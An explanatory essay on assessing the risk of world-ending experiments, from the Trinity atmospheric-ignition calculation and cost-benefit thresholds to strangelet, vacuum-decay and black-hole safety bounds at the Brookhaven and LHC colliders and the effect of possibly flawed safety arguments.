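The physicists did several things that an advocate of risk assessment would recommend. Teller raised the danger about three years before the test, when abandoning or redesigning the bomb would have been far easier than in July 1945. Oppenheimer reported it to his superior at once. Bethe thought the idea absurd but still did the calculation. The project continued in the meantime, so the assessment took little more than the time of a few theorists.

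They also saw a need to reassess the danger for later bombs. In March 1946 Bethe wrote that a detailed consideration would be "absolutely essential" before anyone tested an improved design. In 1951, before the first hydrogen bomb test, Teller asked the physicist Gregory Breit and his group to work through the problem again from first principles. According to Wellerstein's comment in Horgan, the group found some better methods and reached essentially the same conclusion.

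The weakness of the precedent is that everyone known to have judged the danger before Trinity worked on the bomb. Teller, who wanted to build a much larger bomb, chose the man who did the main calculation. If Bethe was right that Compton never saw the results, Compton could not have known whether the project met the limit he supposedly set. Neither Bethe's interview nor Conant's note mentions an elected official who weighed the risk.

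Outsiders could not ask about the danger of ignition before Trinity because they did not know that the bomb existed, but they did ask once they knew. In March 1946 Percy Bridgman, an expert on high-pressure physics, wrote to Bethe that he feared a planned underwater test might ignite the water. He admitted that he knew little nuclear physics, but he found the case for running even the slightest risk of such a catastrophe "exceedingly weak". He also warned that the public might turn against science altogether if it later learned that the safety argument had been flimsy.

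Wartime secrecy was a good reason not to publish the calculation, since doing so would have told Germany about the bomb, but it was a much weaker reason for having no independent review. The project could have asked physicists who had security clearance but no part in designing the weapon to check the calculation for mistakes. Breit's work in 1951 shows that a separate group could redo the calculation in secret.

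The air would not have burned at Trinity even if nobody had done any calculation, so the outcome does not show that the procedure was sound. The procedure should be judged by how good the physicists' reasons were in July 1945, and the unpublished report of 1943 would be the best evidence of that.

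## Why a very small probability can still justify an assessment

In 1942 Bethe thought it incredibly unlikely that an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere, but he did the calculation anyway. The general argument for assessing such a risk has four premises: the loss would be enormous and irreversible, the evidence does not rule it out, an assessment takes little effort compared with the expected loss, and the result could change what people do.

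The first premise is hard to dispute for human extinction, although the word "irreversible" needs some care. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2005) points out that every death is irreversible, and so, in a sense, is a decision to play tennis at eleven this morning. He thinks irreversibility matters partly because it can be worth paying to avoid a permanent loss until more information arrives. An assessment is one way to get that information.

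The fourth premise fails more often. In *The Big One*, a review of the American judge Richard Posner's book *Catastrophe* (2004), Parson (2007) observes that if nothing can reduce the probability of a disaster, the right amount to spend on avoiding it is zero. The same applies to spending on an assessment that nobody will act on.

### The rule, with numbers

Together, the premises imply that an assessment is justified when p × d × L is greater than C. Here p is the probability, before the assessment, that the action would cause the catastrophe, and d is the chance that, if the danger is real, the assessment finds it and people heed the warning. L is the loss from the catastrophe, and C is the cost of the assessment. The product p × d × L is the expected loss that the assessment would avert.

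About 8.2 billion people are alive today. Suppose that an assessment costs $5 million and has a 50% chance of preventing a catastrophe that would otherwise kill everyone. If the probability of the catastrophe is one in a million, the assessment saves 4,100 lives on average, at about $1,200 each. If the probability is one in a billion, it saves about four, at $1.2 million each. At one in a trillion, the cost per expected life saved is $1.2 billion.

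Governments already make such comparisons using the value of a statistical life. Sunstein explains that American agencies calculate this value from the payments people require for accepting small risks. If people must each be paid $60 to accept a 1-in-100,000 risk of death, then 100,000 of them receive a total of $6 million for one expected death. Sunstein used that figure in 2005, and the US Department of Transportation now uses more than $13 million. At $13 million a life, the assessment is well worth its cost if the risk is one in a million, and still good value at one in a billion. It stops being worth its cost at about one in 11 billion.

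These values are for a rich country. Posner used $2 million for an average person worldwide in one of his calculations, which would put the threshold at about one in 1.6 billion. The value of 0.5 for d may also be too high, because Bethe believed that Compton never saw the ignition calculations. If d were 0.005, every figure above would be a hundred times higher, but assessing a one-in-a-million danger would still save lives at about $120,000 each.

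Costs and losses must also cover the same period. Posner (2006), in *Efficient Responses to Catastrophic Risk*, uses the example of a tsunami that kills 250,000 people once a century. That is an average of 2,500 deaths a year, and he compares this annual loss with the annual cost of protection. If a laboratory pays for an assessment only once, p should cover all the years of operation that the assessment informs.

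### Posner and the Brookhaven collider

In *Catastrophe*, Posner applied cost-benefit analysis to the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider at Brookhaven National Laboratory, which began colliding heavy nuclei in 2000. The feared accident involved a strangelet, a hypothetical lump of matter containing particles called strange quarks. If a strangelet were stable and negatively charged, both of which physicists consider highly unlikely, it might absorb nearby nuclei and grow until it had turned the Earth into a ball about 100 metres across.

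Posner guessed that the collider's research was worth $250 million a year. Over ten years, discounted at 3 per cent a year, the research would be worth about $400 million more than the machine's $1.7 billion cost. He put the loss from extinction at $600 trillion, counting 6 billion deaths, doubling them to allow for future lives, and valuing each life at $50,000. With a 1-in-10-million chance of disaster each year, the expected loss over the ten years was about $500 million. This turned the net benefit into a net loss of about $100 million, so Posner concluded that the collider should not go ahead.

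Parson shows how easily the conclusion can change. If the research is worth only $200 million a year, the machine barely pays for itself even if it poses no danger. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 500 million a year, the upper bound from a team at the European laboratory CERN, the expected loss falls to $10 million and the collider is again worth building. Brookhaven's own team gave several upper bounds under different assumptions. The lowest reduces the expected loss to $10,000, and the highest, 1 in 50,000 a year, would raise it to about $100 billion.

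The case for assessing the collider is much sturdier than Posner's case against building it. With an expected loss of $500 million, a $5 million assessment is worthwhile if d is above 1 per cent. Parson puts the actual cost of the assessments, perhaps with a short delay, at somewhere between $100,000 and a few million dollars. An expected loss of $10,000 would not have justified even that, but the bound behind the $10,000 came out of an assessment. Nobody could have used it as a reason not to carry one out. (How far to trust such a bound is another matter, since the reasoning behind it may contain mistakes.)

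Several Harvard physicists rejected the second premise for colliders. In The Harvard Crimson's *SAFE AT ANY SPEED*, one of them called the risk "for all intents and purposes, zero". Another, Gary Feldman, told the newspaper that risk-benefit analysis is useful only if the risk is not zero. Feldman's logic is right, because if p is zero, so is the expected loss. But a physicist needs a reason to set p at zero, and giving that reason begins an assessment.

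The reasons for thinking a probability is low also need checking. Masahiro Morii, for example, argued that the Tevatron, an accelerator near Chicago, had concentrated more energy than the Brookhaven machine for many years. But the Tevatron collided protons with antiprotons, and the strangelet worry was about heavy nuclei. The two assessment teams used a better comparison with the Moon, which has survived bombardment by cosmic rays throughout its history.

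Posner's figure of $50,000 a life is harder to defend. He accepted the usual values of a few million dollars for ordinary risks but cut them a hundredfold for risks below one in a million, partly because people tend to ignore probabilities too small for them to grasp. Parson finds none of his reasons persuasive, and this one seems especially weak, because people who ignore a danger when they can't grasp its probability might not accept it if they could. Using $50,000 a life raises the threshold for a $5 million assessment from about one in 11 billion to about one in 41 million.

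### False alarms and delay

The rule so far leaves out two ways an assessment can do harm. It may stop a harmless project, and even a correct assessment takes time. Let f be the chance that the assessment raises a false alarm and people act on it, B the net benefit of the project, and D the loss from waiting for the result. The rule is then to assess when p × d × L is greater than C + f × B + D.

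For Posner's collider, B is $400 million. If f is 1 per cent, false alarms add $4 million to the expected cost, and postponing the project by three months adds about $3 million at 3 per cent interest. These bring the total to $12 million. If each life is valued at $13 million, the threshold rises from one in 11 billion to about one in 4 billion.

For a technology worth $100 billion, the same false-alarm rate costs $1 billion and the same delay costs $750 million. The threshold is then about one in 30 million, and the $5 million fee hardly matters. Paying a second team $100 million to check the work would be well worth it if that halved the rate of false alarms. But a false alarm may not cost all of B, because people can keep studying the danger and restart the project if it turns out to be safe. In that case, they lose only time.

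An assessment can also prevent people from abandoning a safe project out of unfounded fear, a benefit the rule leaves out. The strangelet scenario caused controversy when Brookhaven was preparing to start its collider, and the laboratory could respond with an analysis.

Sunstein criticizes the Precautionary Principle largely because its supporters overlook the risks that precautions themselves create. Bans on the insecticide DDT protect birds and people from one hazard, but in poor countries they remove what appears to be the most effective weapon against malaria. Expensive precautions can also cause deaths, since they leave people poorer and poverty damages health. Sunstein cites an estimate of one death for every $7 million spent on regulation, though he acknowledges that the link can reasonably be disputed.

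If that estimate is right, a $5 million assessment leads to the loss of about 0.7 of a life, and it saves more lives than are lost only when p is above about one in 6 billion. This threshold is close to the one from the official values, but it does not require putting a price on a life.

Sunstein nevertheless proposes an "Anti-Catastrophe Principle" for cases where nobody can assign a probability to the catastrophe. People should then choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, unless the cost is huge. He would accept a payment of $2 million from every nation if it eliminated the catastrophic dangers of global warming. He is much less sure about halving the world's standard of living for the same purpose, and would want evidence that the catastrophe had a "not-so-low" probability. Without that evidence, he prefers cheaper steps and more research. An assessment is that kind of research,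 so his criticism of precaution does not apply to it. He also concedes that when the threat is extinction, precaution is unlikely to create an equally serious risk. The exception would be restricting a technology that protects people from another existential danger, such as a system for deflecting asteroids.

### How far the case depends on future generations

Apart from Posner's doubling of the deaths, these calculations count only people alive now. Matheny (2007) argues in *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction* that preventing extinction could have a high expected value even if extinction is very unlikely, because all future human lives are at stake. His example was asteroids, and according to the Lifeboat Foundation, he found that people could reduce the danger for about $2.50 per year of life saved.

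Matheny also made an argument that does not depend on the distant future. RealClearScience's *How Much Should We Spend to Avert Our Own Extinction?* (2020) quotes his conclusion that ordinary valuations of life would justify spending $16 billion to $32 billion a year on asteroid defence even if people expected humanity to die out within a generation. At $5 million a life, that equals the value of preventing 3,200 to 6,400 deaths a year. Parson reports an estimate of 1,000 to 10,000 expected deaths a year from asteroids of all sizes, so that spending is reasonable if the defence works.

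However, most of those deaths would probably come from impacts that humanity survives. By Posner's figures, an asteroid two kilometres across would kill 1.5 billion people and has a 1-in-250,000 chance of striking in any year, which gives 6,000 expected deaths a year. One ten kilometres across could kill all 6 billion people then alive, but its chance of striking is about 1 in 100 million a year, so it adds only 60 expected deaths a year.

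Counting future generations makes the sums much larger. According to RealClearScience, the journalist Bryan Walsh valued all present and future lives at $50,000 each, which put the cost of extinction at $150 quintillion. He said this would justify spending up to $750 trillion a year, more than nine times the size of the world economy, on preventing a cataclysmic asteroid strike. The $750 trillion figure implies a 1-in-200,000 chance of extinction each year, which is far too high if only asteroids about ten kilometres across are large enough to cause it. Parson says those arrive every 50 to 100 million years, which would reduce the justified spending to between $1.5 trillion and $3 trillion a year.

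Even the corrected figure is more than most electorates would accept. *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes* makes this objection to longtermism, the view that present decisions should give great weight to effects on the far future. It warns that a longtermist policy could impose extreme costs on living people for minuscule reductions in risk. It argues instead that many measures against catastrophe pass an ordinary cost-benefit test.

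In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, Bostrom (2013) makes the opposing case that even small reductions in existential risk have enormous expected value under many theories of what matters. He calculates that there could be at least 10¹⁶ future lives if the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time. If the rule includes these lives, an assessment is worthwhile even when the probability is one in a trillion, because the cost per expected life drops from $1.2 billion to about $1,000.

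When the probability is below about one in 11 billion, the case for a $5 million assessment depends on people who do not yet exist. Some moral views do not count most of these people. *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction* discusses views on which extinction harms only people who are alive now, or only those who will exist in any case, and on which it is no loss if others never exist. Someone who counts only people alive now could reject an assessment of a one-in-a-trillion risk and still have good reason to want an assessment of a one-in-a-million risk.

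The philosopher David Thorstad questions the size of the future for a different reason. Many people who consider preventing extinction astronomically important also believe that the risk is high. In *High risk, low reward*, he argues that the second belief undermines the first. If the risk stays high century after century, escaping one danger adds little to humanity's expected future, because another is likely to follow. With a constant annual risk, the expected time to extinction is one divided by that risk, so at 0.1 per cent a year it is 1,000 years.

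With 100 million births a year, 1,000 years would bring 100 billion future lives, a hundred-thousandth of Bostrom's figure. Assessing a one-in-a-trillion danger would then cost about $92 million per expected life, which is too much by the official American standard. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that the assumed annual extinction risk of 0.1 per cent is at least ten times too high. At 0.01 per cent, humanity could expect 10,000 years, and the cost would fall to just under $10 million per life, which meets the standard. Whether to assess a one-in-a-trillion danger therefore depends on a background risk that nobody can measure.

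The annual risk may not stay constant either. Bostrom's very long future is plausible if humanity is passing through what Thorstad calls a "time of perils", after which the risk becomes very low. Thorstad says this hypothesis is not well supported. The reply quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who thinks it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low probability of surviving a billion years. Even a 1 per cent chance of surviving that long would mean that humanity's future lasts at least 10 million years on average.

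*Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2024) adds that correcting three common errors pushes the value of reducing existential risk far below the leading estimates. This criticism seriously weakens the case for spending money on one-in-a-trillion dangers for the sake of the distant future. It does not affect the calculations at one in a million and one in a billion, because those did not count future people.

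### Deciding which dangers to study

Even if a probability of one in several billion can justify an assessment, it may not justify investigating every danger that anyone can invent. Martin and Pindyck (2014) show in *Averting Catastrophes* that a society facing many catastrophes cannot evaluate each one separately, because averting all of them may not be worth the cost even if averting any one alone would be. Assessments cost little compared with averting catastrophes, but false alarms would accumulate. With a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, assessing a thousand safe projects would stop about ten of them.

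Possible catastrophes need some screening before they are assessed. According to Sunstein, the philosopher Stephen Gardiner requires a potential catastrophe to meet "some minimal threshold of plausibility" before it calls for precautions. This is sensible, but it does not explain how to recognise a plausible danger. A more definite test has two parts. First, as with any "risk", somebody must be able to state a mechanism whose steps are not ruled out by established science. Second, the action must create physical or technical conditions that are new in some respect on which the mechanism depends.

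Atmospheric ignition passed both parts of the test in 1942, because Teller could explain how the air would burn and the bomb would produce temperatures that nobody had created on Earth. A campfire fails the second part, since people have lit countless fires without igniting the atmosphere. The first performance of a symphony is new, but it fails the first part because nobody can explain how it would end the world. It was reasonable to assess the strangelet danger because it had a stated mechanism and the collider would create collisions new to a laboratory. Part of the assessment was then to check whether cosmic rays had already produced similar collisions in nature.

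The test is principled because both parts bear on quantities in the rule. A long record of similar events without disaster is evidence that p is low, and that evidence is missing when the conditions are new. A mechanism affects d as well as p, because it lets assessors make calculations. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller could compare the energy gained with the energy lost only because they knew how the fire was supposed to spread. Nobody could make a similar calculation for the symphony. Someone could equally claim that cancelling the concert would end the world, and no evidence would favour one claim over the other.

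The test does not depend on the size of the imagined loss. A fantasy therefore cannot pass just because someone makes it more terrible, as it can in the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging.

It is sometimes hard to tell a mechanism from a mere story, and a clever writer can make a weak chain of steps sound scientific. It helps to begin with a very brief assessment, like Bethe's in 1942, and do a longer one only if the first does not rule out the danger.

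The test will also make the opposite error of missing any danger whose mechanism nobody has thought of, and this error is harder to correct. LA-602 did not consider the reaction that produced carbon-14, which spread around the world, and a test based on stated mechanisms would not have identified it.

A danger may also fail the test at first and pass it later. Writing in 2004, Posner set aside superintelligent machines that might attack or enslave people because he thought they would need decades of scientific advance to become a real threat. More than two decades have passed since then.

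## When the calculation itself may be wrong

An assessment can give a catastrophe a very low probability and still contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, worked out how to allow for this. They point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe assuming its own argument is sound. Anyone deciding whether to go ahead needs the probability without that assumption.

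Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the argument is sound. P(X|A) is then the probability of the catastrophe if the argument is sound, and the probability we want is:

P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose physicists report a one-in-a-billion chance that an experiment will destroy the Earth. Their argument looks solid, but we think there is a one-in-a-thousand chance that it has a serious flaw, and a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster if it does. The total risk is then almost exactly one in a billion from the case where the argument is sound, plus one in a million (a thousandth of a thousandth) from the case where it is flawed. That comes to just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure. If the physicists refined their calculation and reported one in a trillion instead, the total would hardly change, because nearly all of it comes from the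 possible flaw.

The same is true if they report that the disaster is impossible. P(X|A) is then zero, but P(X) can still be above zero, because they may be wrong about what is possible.

Doubt about an argument could in principle raise or lower a reported probability. When the reported figure is one in a billion, doubt nearly always raises it, because almost any value we might choose for P(X|not A) is higher. This correction matters only for very small probabilities, and a reported risk of 10 per cent would stay at about 10 per cent.

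### How often arguments fail

Model uncertainty is used broadly here to mean the chance that the theory, model or calculation behind an estimate is wrong. Ord and colleagues used the rate at which journals retract papers as evidence of its size. In a large biomedical database, journals had retracted about 6 papers in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Journals also can't retract a paper for a flaw that nobody has noticed. Physics may be more reliable than medicine, but 1 in 1,000 does not look like a pessimistic guess for P(not A).

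They then divide an argument into a theory, a model and a calculation. To estimate whether an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity. She builds a model from it by choosing which bodies to include and giving them positions, speeds and masses, and then calculates the result. The argument is sound only if the theory and the model are adequate for the purpose and the calculation is correct. If each of the three has a 1-in-1,000 chance of failing, the whole argument has about a 3-in-1,000 chance of failing.

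Calculation errors are the easiest to count. Studies suggest that hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug 1 to 2 per cent of the time, even though a patient's life may depend on it. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11 per cent of the statistical results contained errors. Most of those were slips in rounding or copying, which seldom overturn a conclusion, so 11 per cent would be far too high as an estimate of P(not A). But a small slip can still cause a serious failure. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric ones.

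A failure of theory is harder to guard against. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the flow of heat through the Earth to calculate that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but it is about 4.5 billion years old. Kelvin did not know about radioactivity, which heats the Earth from within, and checking his arithmetic would not have revealed it.

### The Castle Bravo test

The clearest failure of a model came in the American nuclear programme, eight years after the report on atmospheric ignition. On 1 March 1954 the United States exploded a hydrogen bomb at Bikini in the Pacific, in the Castle Bravo test. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago*, scientists had predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, but the bomb released 15. Brookings gives the prediction as 5 to 6 megatons, and Ord and colleagues give it as 4 to 8. The yield was nearly twice the highest of these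 figures.

The bomb's fuel was lithium deuteride, a solid compound of lithium and deuterium. About 40 per cent of the lithium was the isotope lithium-6, and the rest was lithium-7, which has one more neutron. When a neutron strikes lithium-6, it produces tritium, the heaviest of the three natural forms of hydrogen, which fuses readily with deuterium. The designers relied on this reaction. As the Nuclear Secrecy Blog explains, they assumed that only one of the two isotopes would react. But The National Interest's *America's Most Powerful Nuclear Weapon* describes how neutrons also turned lithium-7 into tritium and helium, so a large part of the fuel that the designers had treated as inert added to the explosion. (Ord and colleagues call this the "decay" of lithium-7, which is a small mistake of their own. Lithium-7 is stable and breaks up only when a fast neutron hits it.)

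The fallout spread over 7,000 square miles. It irradiated islanders, American servicemen and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, one of whom died.

The designers left out a reaction, though they understood fusion and nothing suggests that they made arithmetic errors. A wider margin of error on the reactions they did include would have covered the result only by luck. Konopinski, Marvin and Teller had acknowledged in 1946 that their own method had the same limit.

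### Strangelets and the Brookhaven collider

Physicists' most detailed attempts to bound the probability of destroying the world concern particle colliders. Public worry about strangelets at Brookhaven's Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) seems to have begun in 1999. Johnson (2009) recounts in *The Black Hole Case* that the physicist Frank Wilczek, trying to calm fears that the machine would create black holes, mentioned strangelets and called a strangelet disaster "not plausible", which set off a wave of questions in the press.

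Wilczek, Jaffe, Busza and one other physicist then reviewed the dangers for the laboratory. Their paper, *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC*, explains that a strangelet could destroy the Earth only if four conditions held. Strange matter would have to be stable in bulk, and small lumps of it would have to last long enough to come to rest. The lumps would have to be negatively charged, so that they attracted ordinary nuclei. And the collider would have to be able to make one. Theory counts against all four. For instance, the collisions are so hot that they should break up anything as fragile as a strangelet, and they should be less likely to produce one than the lower-energy collisions of earlier machines.

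The reviewers also looked for natural versions of the experiment. Cosmic rays are fast particles from space, and they include some iron nuclei that hit iron in the Moon's surface. About 10²⁸ such collisions have occurred since the Moon formed, at energies matching those of an older Brookhaven accelerator. RHIC would produce about 2 × 10¹¹ collisions in ten years. Since the Moon has not turned into strange matter, the reviewers could put an upper bound on the chance that RHIC would make a dangerous strangelet.

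The bound depends heavily on which natural collisions resemble the artificial ones. If iron nuclei at the older machine's energy are a fair substitute for RHIC's gold nuclei, the chance of disaster over ten years is below 1 in 50 billion. If the iron nuclei must be at RHIC's own energy, the bound rises to 1 in 100,000. If the nuclei must also be gold, the Moon provides no useful bound.

In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999) found a further problem with using the Moon as evidence. A cosmic ray that strikes the Moon hits a stationary nucleus, so any strangelet produced would move at nearly the speed of light and probably break up in collisions with other nuclei. At RHIC, two beams meet head-on, so a strangelet might emerge slowly enough to survive.

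Dar and colleagues considered rare head-on collisions between cosmic rays in space. Slow strangelets from these collisions would drift among the gas that later forms stars, and would eventually consume some of those stars in explosions like supernovae. Astronomers see no more than about five supernovae per galaxy in a thousand years. From this, they calculated that the chance of producing a dangerous strangelet is below 1 in 10¹⁹ per collision, or 1 in 50 million over ten years of running RHIC.

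That argument has a gap too. If strangelets last longer than a ten-millionth of a second but much less than the millions of years a star takes to form, those made in space would decay harmlessly, while one made at RHIC could still reach ordinary matter and start to grow. Jaffe and colleagues consider this scenario contrived but concede that it removes the bound. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), the physicist Adrian Kent lists several more gaps and notes that none of them weakens the theoretical case against strangelets.

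Natural experiments have an advantage over theory because they can provide evidence against a danger even if nobody understands the mechanism. For example, the survival of stars that undergo natural collisions is evidence against the danger from similar artificial ones. But deciding which differences between the natural and artificial collisions matter requires theory, so the two kinds of argument support each other less than two fully independent ones would.

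### Kent's criticism of the bounds

Whether a bound is reassuring depends on what would be lost. Kent (2003), *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, expresses the bounds as expected deaths, using a world population of 6 billion. The bound from supernovae allows up to 120 expected deaths, and the weakest of the usable bounds from the Moon allows up to 60,000. Kent thought no government would have authorised RHIC if it were certain to kill 120 members of the public.

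Alvaro De Rújula, one of the three physicists behind the supernova bound, called it "absurd" to multiply the bound by the world's population. He would have been right if Kent had offered 120 deaths as a forecast, because the true risk could be anywhere below the bound, and Kent says it is exactly zero if current theory is correct. But Dar and colleagues had presented the bound itself as reassurance, so it was fair to ask whether people would accept a risk as high as the bound.

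They had also written that it was safe to run RHIC for 500 million years. But their bound permits a risk of 1 in 500 million a year, and at that rate the chance of destroying the Earth during that period would be about 63 per cent.

The Brookhaven reviewers made a similar slip. The first version of their paper described its weakest usable bound on the risk, about 1 in 10,000, as leaving "a comfortable margin of error". Kent later guessed that they had been misled by how strongly the Moon's survival counts against a near-certain disaster. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, cosmic rays would have made about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and its chance of surviving them all would be e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. But if RHIC had a 1-in-10,000 chance of causing a disaster, the expected number of strangelets would be one, and the Moon would have had a 37 per cent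 chance of surviving, so its survival is only weak evidence against a risk of that size.

After Kent's criticism, the reviewers withdrew the phrase and declined to say what risk would be acceptable. They still considered the theoretical arguments sufficient. As far as Kent knew, Brookhaven never sought new authorisation based on the revised paper.

Kent proposed a limit based on British rules for nuclear waste, which aimed to keep the yearly risk of an accident that might kill about five people below one in a million. For an accident that would kill everyone on Earth, the same number of expected deaths gives a limit of about 1 in 10¹⁵ a year. The supernova bound is about two million times weaker. Kent accepted that his limit might be too strict once the benefits of an experiment are counted, but he thought most people would still reject a risk as high as the supernova bound.

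Kent's paper also contained an error. In 2015 he reported that he had mistakenly doubled the weakest of the Brookhaven bounds, which had gone uncorrected in the published paper for more than a decade. Parson's figure of 1 in 50,000 a year for the collider may come from this mistake, since it is twice the annual rate implied by the original bound of 1 in 10,000 over ten years. The mistake did not affect Kent's conclusions.

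### What our own survival can show

Some physicists have also speculated that empty space is not in its lowest possible energy state, and that a violent enough collision in a collider could create a bubble of space in a lower-energy state. The bubble would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. Jaffe and colleagues cite an estimate that about 10⁴⁷ natural collisions comparable to RHIC's have occurred in the region of space and time that could have affected us. They concluded that the chance of RHIC triggering such a bubble was below 2 in 10³⁶.

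*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) objects that even if such bubbles were common, everyone able to consider the question would be in a region that had so far escaped them. Our survival is therefore much weaker evidence that they are rare than it seems. This bias, which arises because only survivors can collect the evidence, is called an observer selection effect.

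The effect is weaker for strangelets, because people would survive the destruction of a distant star and could see that it was gone. The Moon is a less clear case, because Dar and colleagues estimated that a planet turning into strange matter might explode like a supernova. If the Moon did the same, nobody on Earth might survive to observe it.

Tegmark and Bostrom tried to repair the vacuum argument using the Earth's age. If bubbles often destroyed regions of space, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a bubble arrived. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang. From this they calculated, with 99.9 per cent confidence, that such catastrophes strike a given place less than once in a billion years. They then assumed that natural collisions are at least a thousand times more likely than accelerators to cause one, and put the risk from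 accelerators below 1 in 10¹² a year.

Kent replied in *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* that the repair was also mistaken. A strangelet or an asteroid can destroy only a planet that already exists. If such disasters strike at a constant rate, a planet that formed late has the same chance of lasting 4.6 billion years as one that formed early, so we can't infer the rate from when the Earth formed. He also pointed out that, on cautious assumptions, the Brookhaven review supports a factor of ten, not a thousand.

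Kent's main objection may not apply to vacuum decay, because a bubble that destroyed a region before a planet formed there would have prevented the planet from forming. If so, the argument from the Earth's age still works in the case where Tegmark and Bostrom most needed it, but they are too confident in their figure for accelerators.

### Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider

The reasons for dismissing black holes had changed by the time of the next large machine, CERN's Large Hadron Collider (LHC). The Brookhaven reviewers had calculated that gravity in RHIC's collisions was too weak to form one by a factor of at least 10²². According to *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016), developments in string theory undermined Wilczek's assumptions about why accelerators could not make black holes. In some theories with extra dimensions of space, gravity becomes much stronger at very short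 distances, so the LHC might produce microscopic black holes.

Most physicists expected any such black hole to vanish almost at once by giving off Hawking radiation, which Stephen Hawking had predicted but nobody had observed. In *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (2008), Giddings and Mangano argued that the prediction was robust, then asked what would happen if it were wrong.

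A stable black hole from the LHC would usually carry an electric charge, because the particles that formed it do. Cosmic rays would have made the same objects, and the charge would have slowed these black holes until they stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, yet both have survived. A black hole that lost its charge could avoid being stopped, but the process that removes the charge rests on the same principles as Hawking radiation, so if Hawking radiation failed, the discharge should fail too.

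Giddings and Mangano then supposed that black holes were stable and neutral anyway. Their growth would depend on the distance at which gravity changes from its stronger, extra-dimensional form to the ordinary one. If that distance is below about 20 nanometres, a black hole would grow too slowly to destroy the Earth before the end of its natural life. If it is above about 1.5 nanometres, black holes made by cosmic rays would have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even neutral ones. But astronomers observe such stars that are more than a billion years old. The two ranges overlap, so at least one of these arguments applies at every distance.

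At each uncertain point, they chose the assumption least favourable to safety. They assumed that black holes would grow as fast as possible in the Earth and as slowly as possible in the stars, and that the cosmic rays were mostly heavy nuclei, which would make fewer black holes than protons would.

CERN's official review, *Review of the Safety of LHC Collisions* (Ellis, Giudice and colleagues, 2008), drew on this work. It estimated that cosmic rays have carried out the equivalent of 100,000 complete LHC programmes on the Earth and 10³¹ in the visible universe. These totals are not enough to establish safety, because of the difference in speed that Dar and colleagues had noticed, so the reviewers relied on evidence from dense stars to assess the risk from neutral black holes. For strangelets, they used eight years of measurements from RHIC, which matched a model that treats the collisions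 as a hot furnace, where a strangelet would be about as likely as an ice cube.

Four of the five reviewers worked at CERN, and one of them was Mangano, whose paper the review relied on. This made the review a poor check on his calculations, though it does not mean the reviewers were wrong.

Ord and colleagues praise Giddings and Mangano for arranging their arguments so that each one applies if the one before it fails. They contrast this with the supernova bound, which took about 30 steps in a row. If each step has a 1-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error is about 0.3 per cent, far larger than the risk the calculation was supposed to bound.

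### Whether every risk then has a floor

Ord and colleagues argue that dropping a pencil needs no safety review, because a falling pencil, like the symphony, has no plausible mechanism for ending the world. They are answering the objection that, if any argument can be wrong, no probability can fall below some minimum. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes a related worry, that taking tiny probabilities seriously would prohibit almost anything if the claimed disaster were big enough. Ord and colleagues' reply does not cover strangelets and black holes, which do have a stated mechanism.

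A more general reply is that the floor is P(not A) multiplied by P(X|not A), and the second number can be tiny. A mistake in a safety argument does not create a danger. If an engineer makes a mistake in proving that a bridge will hold, the bridge usually holds anyway. The supernova bound fails if strangelets decay before stars form, but Jaffe and colleagues point out that this possibility does not make RHIC more likely to produce a strangelet. Suppose the supernova argument has a 1-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and the theoretical reasons alone leave a 1-in-a-billion chance of disaster. The possible flaw then adds only one in a trillion to the probability of disaster.

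The one-in-a-million figure in the opening example therefore depends on setting P(X|not A) at one in a thousand, a value Ord and colleagues chose for illustration. They did a similar calculation for the LHC, with a limit of 1,000 expected deaths and a 1-in-10,000 chance that the safety argument was flawed. To stay within the limit, P(X|not A) had to be below 0.15 per cent, and they thought it too bold to assume a value that low without an argument for it.

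This demand seems too strong if "not A" means only that someone has found an error in one part of the case, but more reasonable if it means that every reason for thinking the machine safe has failed. Suppose the four conditions for a strangelet disaster are independent. A person who knew no physics might give each condition an even chance and arrive at 1 in 16. A physicist who still gave each one a 1-in-100 chance after learning of a flaw would arrive at 1 in 100 million. Nobody can measure which estimate is nearer the truth, and a single error in the theory could affect several conditions at once.

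Past failures give some evidence about P(X|not A). The Castle Bravo calculation was badly wrong, but the amount of fuel in the bomb still limited the explosion. Most failed safety arguments have caused harm on that scale or smaller, or no harm at all. But nobody could have recorded a failure that killed everyone, so the record may make this probability look lower than it is. Ord and colleagues suggest testing a risk estimate against smaller, more frequent accidents of the same kind, where the data do not have this bias.

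They also consider the possibility that their own argument is wrong. Even if there is a 90 per cent chance that it is, and that people should take safety reports at face value, the estimated risk in the example still rises from one in a billion to about one in ten million.

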